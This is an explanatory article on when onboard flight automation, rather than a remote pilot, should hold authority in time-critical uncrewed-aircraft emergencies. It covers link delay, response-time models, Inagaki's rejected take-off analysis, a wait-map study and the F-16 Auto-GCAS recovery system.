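# Giving onboard automation, not remote humans, authority over time-critical flight emergencies

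## Why some flight emergencies are too fast for a remote human

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board. It may be a one-kilogram quadcopter or a cargo plane weighing several tonnes. In most cases, a person on the ground directs it over a command link, the radio or satellite connection that carries commands up and aircraft data down. For most of a flight the distance hardly matters, because a routine course change still works if it reaches the aircraft two seconds late.

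The distance starts to matter in a contingency, an abnormal event in flight that calls for a departure from the plan. Some contingencies, such as a storm over the destination, leave an hour to think, while others, such as a stopped rotor or a hillside or another aircraft straight ahead, leave seconds or less. A person on the ground, however skilled, cannot prevent an accident that will happen before they can learn of the danger and get a command to the aircraft. Designers have therefore given onboard software the authority to act by itself in some emergencies, in both crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

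### Who flies an uncrewed aircraft

Today, a remote pilot at a ground station usually commands a single aircraft. *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, by Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, describes this as current practice at the US Department of Defense and NASA. Cargo operators would like to use fewer pilots, who are expensive and in short supply, but this arrangement still needs one for each aircraft. The paper examines a scheme in which a small number of people supervise a larger number of aircraft that largely fly themselves. Each supervisor watches several aircraft and intervenes when needed.

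The paper describes a moment in such a job, when one person near Fort Worth is supervising four aircraft. One has just taken off, one is approaching the Dallas area, one is taxiing at Waco, and one is joining the traffic pattern at a small airfield with no control tower. The supervisor may have to monitor four different kinds of link and talk to several air traffic controllers. If the aircraft at the small airfield meets another aeroplane on a collision course, the supervisor may be busy answering a controller about the one that has just taken off. The paper also describes an alternative in which four people share the four aircraft, and the two aircraft in the hardest surroundings each get their own pilot. This improves response time but gives up the whole saving from having one person supervise several aircraft.

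The rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight are not settled either. In the United States, the final version of those rules, Part 108 of the federal aviation regulations, was still under federal review in early December 2026 (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

### From the event to the command

Eight steps lie between an event on board and a human command taking effect. A sensor on the aircraft registers the event, and the data travel down the link. The human notices, understands what the data mean, decides on a response and enters it at the station. The command travels up, and the aircraft responds, after a delay if it is heavy and its engines are near idle.

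The radio steps are the easiest to time. A direct radio path adds little delay, while a satellite path usually adds more. *Functional Allocation Approach for Separation Assurance for Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Chatterji, Bulusu and colleagues) treats this delay as the main difference between the two kinds of link. A geostationary satellite sits about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal travels about 72,000 kilometres in each direction, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. Sending data down and a command back up therefore takes nearly half a second before any computer processing. Satellites in lower orbits reduce this delay considerably.

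The human steps take longer and vary more. Chatterji and colleagues note that a remote pilot can't feel a vibration, hear an engine change its note or see an aeroplane through the window. The remote pilot's first sign of trouble is usually a change on a display, which somebody has to be watching. Working out what the change means may then be slow, since an altitude reading that has stopped moving could mean level flight, a failed sensor or a stalled link. Entering the command can be quick with a stick and throttle, but slower if the pilot has to type a new waypoint into the flight computer.

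The deadline for all this is the last effective moment, the latest instant at which an available manoeuvre still prevents the accident. The time from the first usable sign of danger to that moment is the time budget. A human on the ground can deal with the event only if

$$t_{\text{sense}}+t_{\text{down}}+t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{understand}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{enter}}+t_{\text{up}}\;\le\;\text{time budget}$$

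The left side doesn't include the aircraft's own response time because the last effective moment already allows for it. That moment comes earlier for an aircraft that responds slowly.

Two aircraft flying head-on at 250 knots each, three nautical miles apart, close at 500 knots and meet in about 22 seconds. If a climb needs 10 seconds to open a safe gap, about 12 seconds remain in which to start it, and a geostationary link uses half a second of that. A remote pilot who is already watching the traffic display might respond in time. A supervisor whose attention is on another aircraft probably would not, since people take seconds to respond to a traffic alert even when they expect one. Onboard software has to sense, compute and move the controls, but it skips the downlink, the four human steps and the uplink.

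### How much time different emergencies leave

Failures that upset the aircraft's balance leave the least time to respond. In a one-kilogram quadcopter hovering on arms 20 centimetres long, each rotor carries about 2.5 newtons. If one stops suddenly, nothing balances the rotor opposite it, and a torque of about 0.5 newton-metres starts to turn the aircraft over. With a moment of inertia of 0.01 kg·m², a plausible value for that size, the quadcopter tilts 30 degrees in 0.15 seconds and is on its side after 0.25 seconds. The satellite delay alone is nearly twice that, so no amount of training would help the remote pilot.

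The time budget is also short during takeoff, because the right action can change as the aircraft gains speed. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) describe a 1999 analysis by the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki, who defined time criticality as the window after an abnormal event within which corrective action must come (the time budget). Their example is an engine failure just before decision speed. Below that speed the right action is to brake, and above it the right action is usually to continue, so a decision to brake that was correct at first can be wrong if it comes late.

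| Contingency | Time available | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A rotor stops in hover | Under a second | 0.25 s until the small quadcopter above is on its side |
| An engine fails just below decision speed | A few seconds | 2.5 s, if the failure comes 10 knots below that speed and the aircraft gains 4 knots a second; the case is in Parasuraman and Byrne |
| Terrain ahead | Seconds | 13 s to impact from one kilometre at 150 knots |
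| Traffic ahead | Seconds to tens of seconds | 22 s in the head-on case above; Chatterji and colleagues give the method, distance divided by closing speed |
| Bad weather on the route | Tens of minutes to hours | Regional traffic managers replan 20 minutes to two hours ahead, according to Chatterji and colleagues |
| Diversion for lack of fuel | Minutes to hours | Depends on the reserve for reaching an alternate airport, which Chatterji and colleagues include in flight planning |

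The figures in the first four rows are calculations for assumed aircraft, not measured limits. The terrain and traffic figures give the time until impact, so the time available to respond is shorter by the length of the escape manoeuvre. The 20 minutes to two hours is a planning horizon, and an aircraft that meets unforecast ice may have much less. Still, the ordering is fairly robust, and the times at the top and bottom of the table differ by about four orders of magnitude. Near the bottom, the pilot has time to confer with the controller and the dispatcher, who plans the flight and shares responsibility for it.

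A contingency can also move up the table while people are working on it. A traffic conflict that is minutes away will be seconds away if nobody resolves it. Sakakeeny and colleagues base their proposal on this. With one pilot per aircraft, the air traffic controller has the main role while the conflict is distant. The role passes to the remote pilot when the controller no longer has time to assess the conflict and talk the pilot through a solution, and then to the aircraft when the pilot has no time to react. With few pilots and many aircraft, the main role shifts one step towards automation at each stage. The pilot may need it even for distant conflicts, ground station software takes over in the middle period, and the aircraft acts at the end, when even the ground station cannot send a solution over the link in time. The paper gives the order of these handovers but not their times, and it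 lists the point at which relying on the pilot stops being safe as an open research question.

### Four ways to divide authority

"The aircraft acts" can mean several things. Engineers have ranked the possibilities since *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-level scale of automation, which runs from a human who gets no help to a computer that decides everything and ignores the human. The report is about the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, which has much in common with uncrewed flight, including delay and noise in the connection between operator and machine. For flight emergencies, four divisions of authority cover the scale.

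| Division of authority | What follows if the human does nothing | Level on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| The human acts, with or without advice from the automation | No action | 1 to 4 |
| The automation proposes an action and waits for consent | No action | 5 |
| The automation announces an action and carries it out unless the human vetoes it | The action, after a delay | 6 |
| The automation acts and reports | The action, at once | 7 (from 8 to 10 it reports less and less) |

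In an emergency the middle column matters most. Under the first two divisions, a late response has the same result as a refusal, which is a crash if there is a hillside ahead. The veto requires a waiting period, which uses up part of the time budget. A 30-second countdown before an automatic diversion does little harm when there are 20 minutes of fuel to spare, but if terrain is 13 seconds away, the aircraft would crash before the countdown ended. Shortening the countdown to two seconds would not help, because a person who needs eight seconds to notice and understand the event could not use the veto in time. The veto therefore suits contingencies with budgets of perhaps a minute or more, and only the last division works for those near the top of the time-budget table.

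Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, argued that a single level of automation is too coarse to describe a whole system. They separated four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and allowed each its own level. A traffic system can gather and analyse data automatically but leave the choice of manoeuvre to the pilot. They were wary of high automation at the decision stage when a mistake could cause serious harm. They made an exception for time-critical decisions, where the operator cannot reliably respond in time. One of their examples is a nuclear reactor that drops its control rods without waiting for human approval.

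The exception also appears in designs for uncrewed aircraft. Chatterji and colleagues describe a central onboard computer that executes time-critical actions automatically. They want the remote pilot to be able to override the computer's other actions, but they list no such power for the time-critical ones.

### A slow human and an absent one

In the cases so far, the remote pilot was at the station with a working link but was too slow. A second reason to automate is that sometimes no human can command the aircraft, because the command link has failed (operators call this "lost link") or the pilot is incapacitated. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, make nearly the same distinction. They place the human "on the loop", supervising a machine that acts independently, where human decisions may not be fast enough, and "out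 of the loop" where regular communication is impossible.

People often conflate two reasons a human may fail in an emergency, responding too slowly and being unable to respond, perhaps because one system can address both. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which flies a fighter away from terrain without pilot action, helps both a pilot who has misjudged a dive and one who has blacked out. Both pilots are in the cockpit, with no link delay, but the first reacts too slowly and the second cannot react at all.

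Automation that covers for a slow human needs authority over a narrow event for a few seconds and can then hand the aircraft back, but automation that covers for an absent human may have to finish the flight. As Sakakeeny and colleagues note, in lost link neither the controller nor the remote pilot can command the aircraft at any time horizon, so the aircraft has to make the slow decisions as well as the fast ones, including where to land and whether to go around a storm. A human would have had time for those slow decisions and might well have made them better.

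With a working link, a supervisor can at least watch a fast manoeuvre and take over afterwards. If the link is lost, people contribute mostly by planning routes and actions before the flight for the onboard computer to carry out. The aircraft can still set its transponder, the device that answers air traffic radar, to a code that means lost link, so that controllers can move other traffic out of the way. That works only if the aircraft behaves predictably, and it does little about small aircraft that are not talking to a controller, or about a second uncrewed aircraft that has also lost its link.

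A supervisor who is busy with three other aircraft for the next 40 seconds might as well be absent for a fourth that needs help. But the link still works, so software in the ground station can do much of the supervisor's job. Onboard authority becomes unavoidable only when the link is down or too few seconds remain to use it.

In all these cases, the aircraft should have the authority to act whenever nobody can count on a human command taking effect before the last effective moment. Parasuraman and Byrne report that Inagaki's model led to much the same rule for events with a fixed time window. Authority here means only the power to act. Sakakeeny and colleagues warn that it does not always coincide with responsibility, and they leave open whether a remote pilot should be responsible for a manoeuvre the aircraft made when there was no time to get the pilot's approval.

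## How to decide which events the automation should handle

To decide whether the automation or a remote pilot should handle an event, a designer has to compare how often each would succeed in the time available. The same pilot may answer one alert in three seconds and the next in fifteen, so a command may not always arrive in time. Automation sometimes fails too.

### Comparing success rates

Write *T* for the time budget and *L* for the total link delay, down and up. Let *F(t)* be the probability that the human notices the event, understands it, chooses a response and enters it within *t* seconds. The link uses up *L*, so the human has *T* − *L* seconds. If the human always picks the right action when there is time to act at all, then

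$$P_{\text{human}} = F(T-L)$$

Based on success rates alone, the automation should handle the event when *a*, the probability that it prevents the accident, is greater than *F(T − L)*.

The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose the link takes two seconds, one each way. That is on the slow side: in tests of a C-band radio link, Reliable Robotics' *GBDAA Final Report* put the uplink delay well within the one second that the DO-377 standard allows. Suppose also that human response times follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of slow responses. The median is 6 seconds and the spread parameter sigma is 0.5, so about two thirds of responses take between 3.6 and 9.9 seconds. The automation succeeds 99% of the time. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the human's success rate is

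$$F(T-L)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\big((T-L)/6\big)}{0.5}\right)$$

A designer can also combine the two by letting the human act first and having the automation act at the last effective moment if no command has arrived. This arrangement fails only if the human is late and the automation also fails, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *F*)(1 − *a*).

| Time budget | Human alone | Automation alone | Human first, automation as backup |
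|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 8% | 99% | 99.1% |
| 8 s | 50% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 10 s | 72% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 15 s | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 21 s | 99% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 30 s | 99.9% | 99% | 99.999% |

The human needs about 21 seconds available to match the automation's 99% success rate. That is more than three times the median response time, because all but the slowest 1% of responses must arrive in time. With ten seconds available, the typical response arrives in time, but more than a quarter of responses are too late.

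The combined arrangement comes out best in every row only because of some strong assumptions, so this result doesn't settle whether the human should always try first.

### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the automation works equally well when it acts last. In practice it may not. An aircraft that starts its escape ten seconds before impact can recover from a gust or a slow engine, while one that waits for the last effective moment has no margin left for either. If the late success rate is *a*′, letting the human go first beats immediate automatic action only when

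$$a' > \frac{a-F(T-L)}{1-F(T-L)}$$

In the example, with a budget of ten seconds, waiting for the human is worthwhile only if the late automation succeeds at least 96.5% of the time. With 15 seconds, 84% would be enough, because the human handles most cases. With five seconds, the threshold is 98.9%, so waiting is worthwhile only if it barely reduces the automation's chance of success, and even then it gains little.

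The human's judgement matters just as much. Suppose a human who responds in time picks the right action with probability *r*, and the automation cannot repair a wrong action. The combined arrangement succeeds with probability *rF* + (1 − *F*)*a*, which is better than automation alone only if *r* exceeds *a*. At *r* = 95% and ten seconds, the combination succeeds 96% of the time and the automation alone 99%. The break-even point at 21 seconds also disappears, because a human who is right 95% of the time never reaches 99%, however much time is available.

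The calculation also treats human lateness and automation failure as independent. They may share a cause, such as a bad altitude reading that confuses the pilot and causes the software to respond wrongly. If the human were late every time the automation failed, the backup arrangement would succeed 99% of the time at ten seconds, the same rate as the automation alone.

Finally, the slow tail of the response-time distribution matters more than the median. If sigma rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the median stays at 6 seconds, the human's success rate at ten seconds falls only from 72% to 64%, but the break-even point moves from 21 to about 41 seconds. A distracted supervisor with a median of 12 seconds has nearly the same break-even point but succeeds only 21% of the time at ten seconds. A designer who tests a few alert pilots and averages their times would learn little about the slow responses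 that determine which events the automation should handle.

### Adding the cost of false alarms

A comparison of success rates covers only real emergencies, but automation with authority to act will also act on false alarms. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *C* the cost of an accident and *c* the cost of an unnecessary manoeuvre. Assume, generously, that the human recognises every false alarm and does nothing. The automation then has the lower expected loss per alarm when

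$$a-F(T-L) \;>\; \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c}{C}$$

If one alarm in ten is real and an unnecessary manoeuvre is a thousandth as bad as an accident, the right side is 0.009, and the break-even point moves only from 21 to 19 seconds. If the manoeuvre is a hundredth as bad as an accident, the break-even point falls to 13 seconds. If, in addition, only one alarm in a hundred is real, the right side reaches 0.99, and no emergency is fast enough to justify automatic action. The solution is then a better detector, because a human who has no time to respond can't handle the emergency either.

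Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, work through a similar problem for cars. A computer judges whether the traffic ahead is dangerous and whether the driver has already braked, and it can be wrong about either. Depending on the design, it then sounds a warning or applies the brakes. Automatic braking prevents an accident whenever both judgements are right. A warning also requires the driver to respond, so it can't prevent more accidents than braking does. False alarms are equally frequent in both designs, but a needless warning annoys the driver, while needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

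They suggest that the computer could reduce false alarms by gathering more data and judging as late as possible. That suits automatic braking, but a late warning gives the driver less time to respond. In aircraft, too, waiting lets the sensors confirm the danger and gives the human a chance to act, but a late alert to a remote pilot may be useless.

In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change they had chosen. The simulated computer never made a mistake, unlike the systems that real drivers and pilots would use, so the experiments show only how people feel about losing authority to a machine that is always right.

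### Beating the average pilot

A regulator has to turn this comparison into a test that a system can pass or fail. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) propose one for small private aeroplanes in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report they wrote as contractors for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The report is not FAA policy. It deals with controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot has not recognised the danger.

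The report requires the system, from the moment it takes over, to do better than an average pilot would have done in the time remaining. In the notation above, *a* must exceed *F*, with both measured from the moment of activation. The report's highlighted sentence instead compares the system's success rate with the average pilot's rate of catastrophe. Taken literally, that standard would be far too lenient. If the pilot would crash once in a thousand times, a system that worked twice in a thousand would pass. The surrounding text makes clear that the system is meant to fail to clear the terrain less often than the pilot would.

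This departs from ordinary safety analysis, which starts with an aircraft in normal flight and limits how often a failure may put it in danger. When Auto-GCAS acts as intended, the aircraft is already in danger, so LeClair and colleagues argue that the system should be judged against what would happen if it did nothing. In their hypothetical case, the system takes over at a point from which one flight in a thousand would hit the ground without it. A system that failed less than once in a thousand times would improve safety, although that failure rate would be too high under ordinary guidance for a catastrophic outcome.

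The criterion is not enough on its own, as the same case shows. If one flight in a thousand would have crashed, the other 999 would have recovered without help, and a system that took over on all of them would be a nuisance. LeClair and colleagues therefore add two requirements: the system must do no harm and must not interfere with normal flying. They want it to wait as long as it can before acting, while still avoiding enough collisions. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an evaluation of a NASA system tuned for a general-aviation aeroplane, likewise measures how well the system protects the aircraft and how often it interferes with the pilot.

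The test also gets easier to pass the later the system acts. While the average pilot still recovers 999 times in 1,000, the system has to be nearly perfect, but once half of pilots would crash, it only has to succeed more than half the time. A poor system could meet the criterion by waiting until the pilot's chances were worse than its own, so a regulator would also need to require a minimum level of protection. LeClair and colleagues recognise a version of this problem when they write that a system which rarely avoided the terrain would not be worth its cost.

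The average pilot is also an imperfect standard. By the time the automation activates, the pilot is often overloaded, disoriented or unconscious, and would do worse than average. A system slightly better than the average pilot would therefore be much better than many of the pilots it rescued. But it would do worse than an expert who is flying low on purpose and knows exactly where the ground is. For an uncrewed aircraft, a fair test would also subtract the link delay from the time the human has to respond, which lowers the standard the automation has to meet.

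LeClair and colleagues limit the argument to last-resort systems such as Auto-GCAS and traffic collision avoidance, which can turn an almost certain accident back into a normal flight. They don't extend it to automated systems in general. A computer that flies the whole route can't be credited with resolving an emergency it created.

### How many seconds a pilot needs

Applying the criterion requires some idea of how an average pilot's chances fall as the available time shrinks. Military test pilots use a rough scale for this when they plan dives towards the ground. The scale measures the time safety margin, which is approximately the minimum time available to recognise an error in the dive and still recover. LeClair and colleagues distinguish this margin from the available reaction time, which is the true time left in the actual flight conditions, but then use the terms interchangeably.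 Either can serve as the time budget here.

They credit the scale to a 2016 work by Gray and describe it as generally accepted among US Air Force test crews:

| Time safety margin | How test crews treat it |
|---|---|
| Over 8 s | Routine, low risk |
| Under 4 s | Medium risk |
| Under 2.5 s | High risk |
| Under 1.5 s | Requires a well-tested and trusted automatic recovery system |

The risk does not rise substantially between eight and four seconds. "High risk" means a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the ground, but LeClair and colleagues caution that nobody has validated these probabilities statistically.

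They also warn that the figures come from alert, highly trained crews making a deliberate manoeuvre. Such a crew knows which dive it is about to fly and what could go wrong, and has its hands on the controls. The remote pilot in the worked example would still be late 28% of the time with eight seconds left after the link delay, a margin that test crews call routine. Even if the test crew sat at the ground station, a two-second link would add two seconds to every line of the scale, so the aircraft would need automatic recovery below 3.5 seconds.

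LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable for Auto-GCAS to act with 4 to 10 seconds left when a civilian pilot is disoriented and unaware of the danger. They base this on limited observations from a campaign of 53 flights, totalling 61 hours, and on comparisons with existing systems. Certification guidance for traffic collision avoidance assumes that a pilot takes five seconds to respond to a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend at once. The advisory arrives 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. Standards for terrain warning systems allow about four to nine seconds or more in a descent of 2,000 feet per minute. The range of 4 to 10 seconds is a reasonable starting point, but it is a judgement, and *F* requires a measured distribution.

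### Inagaki's analysis of the rejected take-off

In a dive towards terrain, the right action stays the same as the time to take it runs out. When an engine fails during take-off, the right action also changes, from stopping to continuing, once the aircraft reaches its decision speed, called V1. Toshiyuki Inagaki, whose definition of time criticality appeared in the previous section, built a probability model of the take-off decision to find out who should make it.

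Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, puts the time available at one or two seconds. In that time the pilot must recognise the engine alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop and begin to pull back the throttles. The model allows for mistakes by both the equipment and the pilot:

- The sensor may report an engine failure that has not happened.
- The pilot may misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.
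- The pilot may hesitate, unable to tell whether the alert is true or false.
- A wrong or late decision has a cost that depends on the circumstances.

Inagaki then computes the expected loss, given that an alert has sounded. He concludes that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and that the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the situation.

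Much of this is because hesitation becomes more dangerous as the aircraft speeds up. Early in the take-off run, a second of doubt uses up some runway but leaves enough to stop, and the pilot may notice something that the sensor cannot detect. Close to V1, the same second can carry the aircraft past the speed at which stopping is safe, and a pilot who then brakes may run off the end of the runway.

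In experiments Inagaki ran with Takae and Moray in 1999, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as letting authority pass between the human and the computer did. An "engine failure" message means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, and pilots sometimes misinterpret it. Inagaki proposed a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead, and found that the pilot could keep authority throughout only with a change of that kind. In an earlier paper on the same model, he also concluded that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

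Near V1, the computer would have to take authority without asking for consent. This conflicts with a common principle of cockpit design, often called human-centred automation, that the human must always keep final authority. Inagaki answers by citing the engineer William Rouse, who wrote in 1988 that a person with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it.

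But the laboratory evidence Inagaki cites is mixed. Hilburn and colleagues found in 1993 that letting the computer decide when to take over a task made performance slightly worse. In a 1994 study by Harris and colleagues, the computer's timing worked better when workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly. Harris and colleagues had also found that tired people were less likely to switch on automation when they were supposed to. The last two results are the most relevant to emergencies, which are abrupt, but the experiments used laboratory tasks such as tracking and system monitoring, not real take-offs.

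Inagaki's summary doesn't give the speeds that separate the three ranges. Those speeds would vary with the runway, the aircraft, the sensor's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. The summary also assumes a pilot on board. For a remote pilot, a two-second link delay would use up all the time available to decide, so the range in which the computer should decide would have to start at a lower speed.

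### Calculating how long to wait

A designer can set rules in advance that assign certain types of event to the automation, such as every imminent terrain collision. Inagaki considers such rules the easiest to build, because the system only has to detect the event. But they take little account of the human's actual workload. The system could measure workload directly, for example from heart rate or pupil size. However, the sensors can be expensive or oversensitive, some operators would object to constant monitoring, and a measurement may reveal an overload only after help was needed.

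*Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) describes software that calculates, for each position of an approaching aircraft, how long the uncrewed aircraft can safely wait for a delayed command. The software does not consider the human's condition. The waiting times form a table, called a "wait map", that the onboard computer consults during the encounter.

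The map comes from a Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of choices whose outcomes are partly random. The model describes the encounter by the other aircraft's relative position in three dimensions, its speed, its heading and the relative vertical speed. Once a second, the uncrewed aircraft either waits or starts to evade. If it waits, the other aircraft may turn, change speed, climb or descend, with probabilities that Tabassum and Bai set in advance.

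Evading earns a reward of zero and ends the process. Each second of waiting earns one point, minus a penalty that grows as the aircraft get closer. The net reward turns negative when the predicted horizontal miss distance is below 1,220 metres and the vertical separation is below 122 metres. The value *V* of a situation *s* is then, in effect,

$$V(s)=\max\Big\{0,\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,\big[R(s')+\gamma V(s')\big]\Big\}$$

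where *s*′ is a possible situation one second later, *P* its probability, *R* the reward for waiting and γ a factor slightly below one that gives later rewards less weight. The aircraft should wait as long as the sum is positive.

Tabassum and Bai calculate a waiting time in seconds by following the possible paths from each situation to a loss of "well clear", the standard minimum separation from other aircraft, and averaging the times. The results range from 1 to 40 seconds, mostly between 5 and 10, and are shorter when the aircraft meet head-on than when one overtakes the other. Because the figure is an average, a waiting time of eight seconds can include some paths on which separation is lost in three. The onboard system therefore takes over if the waiting time on the map is less than four seconds, or if a separate projection predicts a loss of well clear within a set time.

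If the pilot's command arrives during the wait, the computer checks whether it is still safe. If it is, the aircraft flies it unchanged. If not, the computer looks first for a safe manoeuvre in the same direction, such as a sharper right turn, then for one in the same plane, and finally for any safe manoeuvre. So a command that arrives too late to fly as sent can still influence what the aircraft does.

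Tabassum and Bai tested the design in 10,000 simulated encounters of four minutes each, with a computer model in place of the human pilot. They compared it with a baseline in which the onboard system took over whenever a pilot command was missing. When link delays varied around five seconds, the design reduced these takeovers by 88%. Use of pilot commands rose by an average of 15.81% across the test conditions. The waiting caused no near mid-air collisions, which the study defines as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 120 feet vertically.

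The 15.81% figure covers commands that the aircraft received, including those the computer then modified. When delays varied, the number of commands flown exactly as the pilot sent them rose by about 7.6%. On average, 84% of the modified commands kept the pilot's chosen plane and direction, and the rest kept only the plane.

Zero near-collisions in 10,000 encounters is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 10,000. Many of the encounters were also fairly mild. Tabassum and Bai drew the horizontal miss distance evenly from 0 to 2,750 metres and the vertical one from 915 metres below to 915 metres above. If those draws were independent, only about 22 of the 10,000 pairs would have passed within near-collision distance without any manoeuvring.

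With varying delays, waiting also slightly increased the share of sampled moments in which the aircraft were too close to count as well clear, from about 1.6 to 1.9 in 10,000, although this happened in fewer separate encounters. Tabassum and Bai classify the risk as "remote" on an FAA scale of events per flight hour, but they calculate the hourly figure by dividing this share by the total number of simulated hours. The result is not an hourly rate, because running more simulations would shrink it without making any flight safer. Their separate measure of severity is more reassuring, since even the worst loss of separation scored well short of significant.

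The simulation could not show whether involving the pilot improves the outcome. The model pilot chose its manoeuvres with DAIDALUS, a detect-and-avoid program, so it had no knowledge or judgement that software lacked. The average sideways detour was about 1,690 metres with or without the wait map. A real pilot might know from the radio that the other aircraft is about to turn, which would make waiting a few seconds worthwhile. But the pilot might also misunderstand the encounter and send a worse command than the computer's own. Trials with real pilots could estimate both *F*, the chance of a response in time, and *r*, the chance that the response is right.

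## Automatic ground collision avoidance

Of all time-critical emergencies, a collision with the ground is probably the easiest for a computer to predict, because terrain doesn't move and its height is already mapped. A computer that knows the aircraft's position and motion can calculate how long it can safely wait before taking control. Auto-GCAS does this on fighter aircraft and takes over just before that time runs out. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it over nearly three decades, and the US Air Force has flown it on F-16s since late 2014.

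*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover, when the jet was at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. During the third call, Auto-GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

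The instructor was in much the same position as a remote pilot, except that his link carried only his voice. Judging by the jet's average rate of descent, about four seconds passed between his first call and the automatic recovery. If he had been able to send commands to the jet, he might just have saved it, but only because he was an expert already watching that one aircraft.

The Air Force almost did without the system. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the service's own magazine, reports that the system worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a colonel who was both a pilot and a physician, found that the analysis had not accounted for flying hours. After including them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because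 of combat or mechanical failure.

### How a recovery works

Auto-GCAS estimates the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from GPS and other navigation equipment. It then compares the estimate with a stored terrain map, so it needs no forward-looking sensor. If the position, altitude or airspeed data become too inaccurate, LeClair and colleagues want the system to go into standby, since a recovery based on bad data could be worse than none.

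The computer then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to escape immediately. Simply extending the present course would not be much use, since every dive eventually meets the ground and most dives are deliberate. The prediction includes the time the aircraft needs to roll upright and begin its climb. The computer compares this path with the terrain beneath it and subtracts a safety buffer. For escape path *i*, the remaining margin is

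$$m_i=\min_t\big[h_i(t)-h_{\text{terrain},i}(t)\big]-h_{\text{buffer}}$$

where *h* is height and *t* is time after the start of the escape. The system acts when the largest of these margins is about to reach zero. With a single escape path, that is when the path is about to become unusable. With several, the system can let some of them go and wait for the last.

On the F-16 the recovery is a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. The strength of the pull largely determines how long the system can wait. If the speed stays constant and the pull begins at full strength, the height lost in coming out of a dive is

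$$\Delta h=\frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}$$

where *V* is the speed, γ the dive angle and *n* the load factor, which is 5 in a 5 g pull. In a 45-degree dive at 400 knots, a 5 g pull uses about 305 metres of height. A 2 g pull uses about 1,110 metres, so an aircraft that could pull only 2 g would have to start five and a half seconds earlier.

The computer also has to repeat the calculation often, because in the same dive the aircraft descends 145 metres every second. LeClair and colleagues note that one update a second, the minimum in the standard for terrain warning systems, has not been enough to prevent unnecessary activations.

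Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the autopilot on the F-16 and F-35 disengages and the pilot resumes control. This suits a pilot who was briefly distracted, but a pilot who blacks out from high g is incapacitated for 28 seconds, according to research cited in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025). The aircraft could be heading down again before the pilot recovers, and the system would have to act a second time.

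For private aeroplanes, LeClair and colleagues would instead have the aircraft keep climbing on whatever heading it had when it cleared the terrain, which is likely to be close to the pilot's intended heading. They advise against levelling off, because an aircraft still below the top of a ridge could fly into it. They also advise against continuing the last manoeuvre. If the system had ordered a 180-degree turn and the aircraft was clear after 45 degrees, the rest of the turn could take it past the safe direction and towards other terrain.

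### Why it waits so long

Shapiro sets out the three rules, which the developers call tenets, that govern the design in order of priority. First, the system must do no harm, so it may not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, ground attack, air combat or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions.

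A safety system that puts staying out of the pilot's way above preventing the accident can prevent more crashes overall, because pilots are more likely to leave it on. LeClair and colleagues point out that pilots tend to ignore or disable terrain warnings that go off too often. Suppose one system prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, but pilots leave it on for only 70% of their flying. If the risk is the same throughout, it prevents about 69% of crashes overall, fewer than a system that prevents only 90% but stays on all the time.

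Auto-GCAS acts late because of the rule against interfering. A fighter pilot may dive at a target and plan to pull out with a few seconds to spare, so a system that acted ten seconds before impact would interrupt many attacks that were going to plan. Auto-GCAS has to wait until a competent pilot would already have pulled up, and by then only a hard pull will avoid the ground.

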